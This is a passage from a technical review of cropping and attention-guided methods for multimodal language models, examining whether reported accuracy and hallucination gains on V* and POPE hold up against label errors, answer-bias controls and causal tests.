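On A-OKVQA, LookWise skipped 68% of the crops and cut the running time from 26 minutes to 13. Accuracy rose from 71.96% to 73.10%, or 13 more correct answers out of 1,145. That result used the best of three thresholds tuned on A-OKVQA. A fixed threshold of 0.92 gave one more correct answer than cropping every time, so the reduction in running time on this benchmark is better established than the gain in accuracy. On V*, LookWise skipped 23% of the crops, but the running time rose from 64 to 78 minutes, probably because the method has to answer every question once before deciding whether to crop.

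Other failures come from a crop in the wrong place. For a question about a steel ladder and a wagon, relative attention highlighted only the ladder. For a question about a child, it highlighted an adult who stood out more. To address this, LookWise first has the model list the objects in the question. It then prompts the model with "where is the" followed by each object's name, and reads the attention from the words of that name.

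When this kind of localisation replaced ViCrop's, accuracy on V* rose from 75.9% to 85.9% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and from 56.0% to 62.8% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. On HR-Bench 4K, the Qwen model's accuracy rose from 66.4% to 72.5%. Shen and colleagues also changed how the software picks the crop size, so the gains can't all be credited to the new map. But the map works without a generic prompt, and the results suggest that naming the target can help more than cancelling attention to everything else.

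A crop can also be too small. Zhu and colleagues set a minimum crop size because crops much smaller than CLIP's input size of 336 by 336 pixels produce poor visual tokens.

### Models trained to crop for themselves

SEAL, introduced in the same paper as V*, is an early model of this kind. Zhang and colleagues compared it with LLaVA-1.5 plus relative attention. SEAL scored higher on V* (75.3% vs. 62.3%) but lower on TextVQA (36.3% vs. 55.2%), and it took more than twice as long per question.

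Newer systems such as DeepEyes, Pixel Reasoner and Mini-o3 crop the image while answering. The model outputs the coordinates of a box, and software cuts that region from the original image and adds it to the conversation. Training rewards correct answers. In some systems, the model first learns to imitate worked examples from a stronger model.

*Learning to Focus and Precise Cropping* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models use what they crop by replacing each crop with random noise or with the correct region. The table gives accuracy on V*, in percent, for DeepEyes and CoF, a model trained on worked examples.

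| Model and token limit for the full image | Own crop | Noise | Correct region |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes, 16,384 | 85.9 | 85.4 | 87.5 |
| CoF, 16,384 | 88.5 | 82.2 | 89.0 |
| DeepEyes, 1,024 | 75.9 | 74.8 | 77.5 |
| CoF, 1,024 | 72.8 | 68.1 | 83.8 |

With noise, DeepEyes gave one fewer correct answer out of 191 at the higher limit. It often chose an answer before cropping the image to confirm it. According to Zhao and colleagues, the crops in training were no sharper than the full image, so training gave the model no incentive to rely on them. A trained model's lead over the original may therefore come from the training, with little contribution from the crops. CoF depended more on its crops, and better-placed ones would have raised its score by 11 points at the lower limit.

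To fix this, they shrink the full image during training until the model's answer changes, while still cutting crops from the sharp original. A second stage rewards accurate boxes, using 256 images marked by hand. With 1,024 tokens for the full image, the resulting 7B model scored 80.6% on V*. On HR-Bench 8K, it scored 72.1% and took 2.8 seconds per question, compared with 69.5% and 12.4 seconds for DeepEyes, which had 16 times the token limit.

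*Look Where It Matters* (2026) trains Qwen2.5-VL-7B to work similarly, but with much coarser crops. The model starts with the image at half its height and width, and can request one or more of the four quadrants, four halves, the centre and the whole image in full detail. Picking a quadrant takes far less precision than thresholding an attention map.

V* is becoming too easy a benchmark for ranking these methods. In Zhao and colleagues' tests with 16,384 tokens, their own model scored 89.5%, Mini-o3 88.0% and DeepEyes 85.9%. SD-RPN also reached 89.5% with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A model that scores 90% misses only 19 questions. DeepEyes' developers had reported 90.1%, but without shuffling the answer options. These are also small open models, well behind the strongest systems of late 2026. Shi, Gan and Jiang found that even those systems miss small targets when the image is large enough.

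### Choosing regions inside the model

Song, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze Attention*, train a model to select regions of the image without cropping it. The software divides the 576 visual tokens into 16 blocks of 6 by 6 and averages the keys in each block g into a single vector d_g. Whenever the model generates a token, each attention head scores every block by

s_g = q · d_g

where q is the head's query. The head then attends only to the highest-scoring blocks, the text, and four extra tokens that summarise the whole image. The blocks it leaves out stay in memory, so it can return to them for a later word. In one example, the selected regions moved from the flowers to the cat to the grass as the model described each in turn.

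The researchers trained versions with and without this selection on the same data. Attending to a quarter of the visual tokens raised the average score on 13 image benchmarks from 59.7 to 61.2, and accuracy on TextVQA from 64.2% to 66.2%. With an eighth of the tokens, the average was 60.4. The two-point gain on TextVQA is about the same as the one Ge and colleagues got by changing attention inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Neither method enlarges any part of the image, and both gained much less than methods that give the model a closer view of the text.

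## Do answers become less hallucinated or more faithful?

A closer view of a sign makes it easier to read, but a model that reads signs well may still report objects that aren't in the image. The ViCrop, CARVE and PromptCD papers test for such invented objects with only one benchmark, POPE. It has 9,000 yes-or-no questions about 500 photographs from COCO, a large collection in which annotators recorded which of 80 kinds of object appear in each image.

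### The scores on POPE

The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method and model | Plain model | With the method | Fall in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARVE, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 86.9 | 88.4 | 11% |
| CARVE, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 87.0 | 89.7 | 21% |
| CARVE, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 83.6 | 89.0 | 33% |
| CARVE, LLaVA-1.5-13B | 84.6 | 90.7 | 40% |
| ViCrop, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 85.27 | 87.25 | 13% |
| ViCrop, InstructBLIP | 84.89 | 86.64 | 12% |

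Ge and colleagues got these CARVE scores with attention from the final generated token. Zhang and colleagues tested ViCrop with relative attention on 8,910 of the questions. Bi and colleagues report POPE scores for PromptCD that are again the same as CARVE's, this time the CARVE scores with attention from all tokens.

CARVE's gain on LLaVA-1.5-7B may be partly due to a low starting score. CARVE raised the model's score on POPE from 83.6% to 89.0%, a gain of 5.4 points. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) reports an average of 85.5% for the same plain model, close to Zhang and colleagues' figure. Its score on the hardest third of POPE alone was 83.6%, the same as CARVE's starting score for the whole benchmark. Measured from 85.5%, a rise to 89.0% would be a gain of 3.5 points.

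It's also unclear how much the generic prompt contributes. ViCrop's gradient-weighted map, which doesn't use one, reached 87.03% on LLaVA-1.5, with about 20 fewer correct answers than relative attention. Some filtering seems necessary, since crops from raw attention lowered the POPE score in Shi, Pei and colleagues' test, whereas ViCrop's crops raised it.

### Invented objects and missed objects

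A model can make two kinds of error on POPE. It can report an absent object, which is an object hallucination, or deny a present one, which is a miss. Exactly half of the questions concern present objects, so the accuracy a and the share y of "yes" answers determine both error rates:

hallucination rate = y + 0.5 − a

miss rate = 1.5 − a − y

The hallucination rate here is the share of absent objects that the model reports as present, and the miss rate is the share of present objects that it denies. The ViCrop, CARVE and PromptCD papers report accuracy but not how often the model answers "yes", so the two rates can't be calculated separately. With equal numbers of present and absent objects, an accuracy of 89.0% shows only that the two rates add up to 22%.

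*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that the plain LLaVA-1.5-7B wrongly identified about 260 of 4,500 absent objects as present and missed 1,047 of 4,500 present ones. About four in five of its errors on this hallucination benchmark were therefore missed objects rather than hallucinations.

Removing all those hallucinations would raise accuracy by only 2.9 points. CARVE's reported gain on this model is almost twice as large, so much of it must come from recognising objects that the model had missed, unless the unmodified model in CARVE's tests made a very different mix of errors. Enlargement could explain this, because POPE's photographs average 584 by 478 pixels and LLaVA-1.5 shrinks them to fit its 336-pixel input. A crop at full size shows an object about 1.7 times as wide.

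Hallucination could even have increased. If CARVE made the model recognise 600 more present objects and report 114 more absent ones, accuracy would still rise by 5.4 points.

POPE also repeats some of its questions. Its three versions, with 3,000 questions each, choose the absent objects differently but share the same 1,500 questions about present objects. One newly recognised object therefore adds three correct answers to the total, and the 1,047 misses are 349 misses counted three times.

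### Why descriptions are a difficult test

Hallucination is a bigger problem in free descriptions than in yes-or-no answers. The usual test for descriptions, CHAIR, compares the objects in a caption with COCO's labels. It gives the share of captions with at least one invented object and the share of all mentioned objects that are invented. Another benchmark, AMBER, also covers invented attributes and relations. The three cropping papers don't report results on CHAIR or AMBER.

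CARVE in its present form doesn't suit a test like CHAIR. Bendre and colleagues ran CHAIR with the prompt "Describe this image in detail," which is also one of the five generic prompts that Ge and colleagues tried. When the task is to describe the image, the task prompt and the generic prompt are nearly equivalent, so the ratio of their attention maps is close to 1 everywhere. CARVE would still discard most of the photograph. The model would then probably mention fewer objects and invent fewer, which would improve its CHAIR score without making it more reliable.

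A better use might be to let the model describe the full image first, then ask it a yes-or-no question about each object it mentioned, with a new crop each time. An evaluation would need to count both the invented objects removed and the real ones wrongly removed.

### When the object isn't there

When a question is about an object that isn't in the image, there is no correct region to crop, but CARVE always selects one, even if the contrast is weak. If someone asks about a chair in a photograph of a dining table without chairs, the crop may show whatever looks most like a chair, or its location may depend on small fluctuations in attention.

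This can still help. A dining table is a strong cue for chairs. If the crop shows only a window, the cue is gone and the model will probably answer "no". That answer is correct, but the model no longer has any evidence about the rest of the room.

The same deletion is harmful when a chair is present. If the chair is in a corner and the map highlights the table, CARVE removes the chair, and the model answers that there is none, which is true only of the cropped image. The crop could also isolate something that looks like a chair, such as a stack of boxes, without the surroundings that would identify it. ViCrop keeps the original photograph, so it can't delete the chair, but it also keeps the misleading table.

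Hiding most of every photograph would make the model answer "no" more often, which would reduce hallucinations and increase misses. For the plain LLaVA-1.5-7B, this could add at most the 2.9 points above, minus any new misses, so CARVE's gain probably doesn't come only from hiding parts of the photograph.

The safeguard suggested earlier, leaving the image unchanged when the two maps barely differ, might also help here. If no region gets much more attention with the question than with the generic prompt, the object in question may well be absent. One could test this by comparing the highest ratio between the two maps for present and absent objects in the same photographs.

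### The balance of yes and no

Higher scores on POPE may not mean less hallucination. Several versions of contrastive decoding, which compares word scores under two inputs, had raised POPE scores, and their developers interpreted this as a reduction in hallucination. Yin and colleagues found that the method mostly made models answer "yes" more often.

On the version of POPE with randomly chosen absent objects, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" to 39.2% of questions with the clear image and 28.2% with a distorted one. Using the distorted image as the negative input, and so subtracting its scores, therefore pushed the answers towards "yes". This raised accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6%, because the plain model had answered "yes" too rarely. On the hardest questions about images from another collection, GQA, the plain model already answered "yes" 54.0% of the time. The same method raised that to 63.3%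 and lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 78.0%.

As controls, Yin and colleagues tried two tricks that add no information about the image. One added a line to the prompt asking the model to say "yes" where possible, and the other forced a "yes" whenever the probabilities of the two answers were close. The table shows their results for LLaVA-1.5-7B as percentages, averaged over the three COCO versions of POPE. The error rates follow from the two formulas above.

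| Method | Accuracy | Present objects missed | Absent objects reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 85.5 | 23.8 | 5.2 |
| Contrast with a distorted image | 85.6 | 15.0 | 13.9 |
| Contrast with less relevant visual tokens (SID) | 85.1 | 19.8 | 10.0 |
| Prompt favouring "yes" | 85.8 | 22.2 | 6.1 |
| Forced "yes" on close calls | 86.8 | 16.2 | 10.1 |

The forced "yes" beat both contrastive methods on accuracy. Contrasting with a distorted image left accuracy almost unchanged but more than doubled the rate of object hallucination.

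Another control tested the plausibility cut-off, which excludes unlikely words. In one example, the model gave "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%. Sampling from these probabilities would sometimes produce "yes", but the cut-off excludes it, so the model always answers "no". On the hardest GQA questions, the cut-off alone raised accuracy with sampling from 75.1% to 76.3%, and adding the contrast with a distorted image raised it only to 76.4%.

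In further controls, Bendre and colleagues added the same constant to the "yes" score of every question. This raised LLaVA-1.5-7B from 85.49% to 86.86%, above all three contrastive methods they tested. In captioning, always choosing the most probable word also worked better than the contrast. The share of captions with an invented object was 57.4% with random sampling, 57.2% with sampling and the distorted-image contrast, and 50.0% with the most probable word. Replacing the contrastive correction with random noise of similar size gave 51.4%.

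Their conclusion that the correction carries no information about hallucination seems too strong for SID. SID raised the "yes" score by an average of 3.11 for objects that the model correctly reported and 1.61 for objects that it invented, and this difference helps to tell real objects from invented ones. When a question offers several objects to choose from, the shared part of the increase cancels, which may be why SID did well in the multiple-choice tests by Chen, Li and colleagues described earlier.

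The lesson applies only in part to attention maps. CARVE and ViCrop subtract nothing from the output scores, so they don't inherently favour "yes". Ge and colleagues also chose the most probable word for both the plain model and CARVE in their main tests, which rules out the sampling effect. Even at its best setting, a constant shift gained LLaVA-1.5-7B only 1.4 points. ViCrop gained 2.0, and CARVE's final score was 2.1 points above the constant shift's best score. Changing the balance of answers is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gain.

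A crop could still change that balance, since enlarging may encourage "yes" and masking may encourage "no". A good control would answer each question using the crop made for a different question about the same photograph. If accuracy rose just as much, the gain wouldn't come from finding the right region. Yin and colleagues also ask researchers to count the correct answers that a method turns into wrong ones. Ge and colleagues did this for V* but not for POPE.

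### Errors in the labels

Some of POPE's labels are wrong. For *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025), two people rechecked all 500 photographs. They found that 9.3% of the "yes" labels were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous. The original annotators had mistaken a scooter for a motorcycle and parsley for broccoli, for example. Only 1.7% of the "no" labels were wrong, often because the object was barely visible, such as a person behind glass, and 4.3% were ambiguous. The ambiguous cases include whether a teddy bear counts as a bear.

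By these figures, someone who answered every clear question correctly would score between about 85.5% and 94.5% on the original labels, depending on how many of their answers to the ambiguous questions matched, and about 90% if half did. CARVE's two LLaVA scores, 89.0% and 90.7%, are in this range. A model that scores 90% could therefore be close to perfect, or it could be making real mistakes while matching some of the annotators' errors. The second is realistic for LLaVA-1.5, because its training data drew on COCO images and labels.

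The label errors matter most for misses, and most of CARVE's gain seems to come from reducing misses. About 23% of the "yes" labels are wrong or ambiguous, and the plain LLaVA-1.5-7B missed about 23% of the objects labeled as present. These two groups may overlap heavily, though they can't be identical. PaliGemma-3B, a small Google model with a similar miss rate, had 340 misses on the original labels and 157 on the corrected ones.

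Suppose a model correctly says there is no motorcycle in the photograph of the scooter, but this counts as an error on POPE. If cropping the image then changes the answer to "yes", the score goes up even though the new answer is a hallucination.

Correcting the labels also changed the models' ranking. InternVL2.5-26B, which answered "yes" to 54% of the original questions, fell from first to tenth of 17 models on POPE's main score. The original labels give an advantage to models that readily answer "yes", so they could also give one to a method that encourages "yes" answers.

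Label errors can matter a lot when scores are already high. *SpecLook* (2026) describes a method that sometimes lets a model answer from a single view of the image instead of inspecting it step by step. On POPE, 234 of these early answers were marked wrong. With corrected labels, 137 of them were right, 41 concerned ambiguous cases, and 56 were still wrong. But correcting labels doesn't necessarily erase a method's gain. On the hardest questions, the method's lead over a rival grew from 1.3 points to 1.6 with one underlying model and 1.8 with another.

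This comparison needed no new runs because the same answers could be marked again. Ge and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues could do the same with saved answers.

### Answers from a masked image

A correct answer about an object may still not be faithful, since a model can answer "yes" when asked about a chair at a dining table just because the two usually appear together. CARVE has a clear advantage here because its final pass receives only the retained region, so any visual evidence behind the answer must come from that region, which a user can inspect. ViCrop keeps the original image, so its answer may rely on evidence outside the crop.

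However, the retained region doesn't guarantee a faithful answer. The model can still ignore it and follow an expectation, such as that an Adidas logo has three stripes, even when a tight crop shows four. Replacing the region with noise, as Zhao, Tan and colleagues did with the crops in DeepEyes, could measure how often this happens. Answers that stay the same don't depend on the region.

Real evidence can also mislead a model when a crop leaves out context. If a crop of a "No parking" sign contains only the word "parking", the model may answer that drivers can park there. That answer is based on evidence in the crop, but it isn't faithful to the original photograph.

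CARVE's choice of region also depends on a first pass in which the model may already have settled on a wrong answer. Bendre and colleagues tracked how the answer forms in LLaVA-1.5-7B by applying the model's output step to each layer's vector and comparing the scores for "yes" and "no". When the model invented an object, the wrong "yes" had emerged by layer 12. CARVE takes its maps from layers 20 to 25, so they may partly show where the model attends after it has formed an answer.

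The same experiment suggests that the model's internal vectors often contained better information than its answers reflected. A simple classifier could use the vectors from layer 8 onwards to tell whether an object was present. Its accuracy may be somewhat inflated, because each question about a present object appears three times, and copies of the same question may have been in both the training and the test data.

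Attention from the last generated token adds to the problem, because that token can also draw on the answer so far. If the model has written "parrot", the next token may attend to whatever made the bird look like a parrot. On POPE, using the last token gave better results than using the first for all four models. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 89.0% with the last token and 86.8% with the first, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 89.7% and 87.9%. Since POPE answers are usually a single word, the last step probably comes after the model has produced its "yes" or "no".

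The higher accuracy suggests that these maps help more often than they reinforce mistakes, but it doesn't show how often a wrong first answer leads to a crop that supports it. One could test this by replacing the first answer with its opposite and regenerating the map. If the crop moves, the method is partly selecting evidence to fit the answer it was given.

### Whether attention explains an answer

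Whether a crop explains a model's answer depends on a broader dispute over whether attention explains model behaviour. Sceptics point out that an attention weight measures how much of a token's value vector enters a sum, but not what that vector contains or what later layers do with the result. Attention sinks support this objection. Defenders can reply that attention often leads to crops that correct the answer. But a map can help find evidence without explaining why the model gave its first answer.

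Experiments that change the image or the model's internal vectors are more informative than a heat map. In *V-SEAM*, Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025) edited photographs from GQA to change only one object, attribute or relation, for example by turning a red object green. They discarded about 10% of the edits, which had either failed or changed other parts of the image. They also kept only cases where LLaVA-1.5 or InstructBLIP answered correctly from the original photograph and stopped giving that answer after the edit.

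They then used activation patching, which copies internal vectors from one run of a model into another. While the model processed the edited photograph, they replaced the vectors for the edited part with those from the original, at one layer at a time. The effect is

Δℓ = ℓ(edited image with patch) − ℓ(edited image)

where ℓ is the score of the original answer before softmax. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the score of "red" is 12 for the edited photograph and 16 after patching. The effect is then 4, which means that the patched vectors carried information about the colour.

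In these tests, layers 5 to 10 mattered most for objects, and layers 9 to 15 for attributes and relations. Attention mainly brought in conspicuous cues such as colour, while the feed-forward networks played a larger part in the final decision. An attention map doesn't show what the feed-forward networks do.

To test individual attention heads, the researchers replaced one head's output with the average output of the others in its layer and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. Some heads helped the model answer correctly, while others made wrong answers more likely. Strengthening the helpful heads and weakening the harmful ones improved accuracy for both models on three benchmarks.

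CARVE and ViCrop average the attention of all heads in a layer, so a bright patch may partly reflect heads that push the model toward wrong answers. Dividing by generic attention doesn't solve this, because if a harmful head responds only to the question, its attention isn't part of the generic pattern and the contrast will make it stand out. Wang and colleagues ranked heads by their effect on the answer, not by where they attend, so how often harmful heads distort a map has yet to be tested.

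CARVE's final pass also provides a causal test. If the model gives an answer from the retained region alone, that region and the question were enough to produce it. This explains the second answer better than a heat map would, but it doesn't explain the first, which the model gave with the whole photograph available.

### The claim that grounding corrects hallucinations

Ge and colleagues write in a caption to a set of example images that "precise grounding corrects initial hallucinations." The examples show wrong answers becoming right as the mask removes more of the background. Bi and colleagues make the same claim for PromptCD.

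In the earlier examples of the Bridgestone sign and the mugs, the model failed to find or recognise something that was in the image, so neither is an object hallucination.

The examples also show each photograph at several mask settings. The Bridgestone answer became correct when CARVE kept about 30% of the image, and the mug answer at about 20%. A user with a new photograph can't tell which setting works without already knowing the right answer. The accuracy tests on other benchmarks avoid this problem by using one setting throughout, but they don't separate hallucinations from other errors.

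The evidence does not fully support the claim about hallucination. CARVE's published POPE scores are compatible with a reduction in invented objects, but also with no reduction at all. The error counts for the plain LLaVA-1.5-7B suggest that much of the gain comes from better recognition of real objects.
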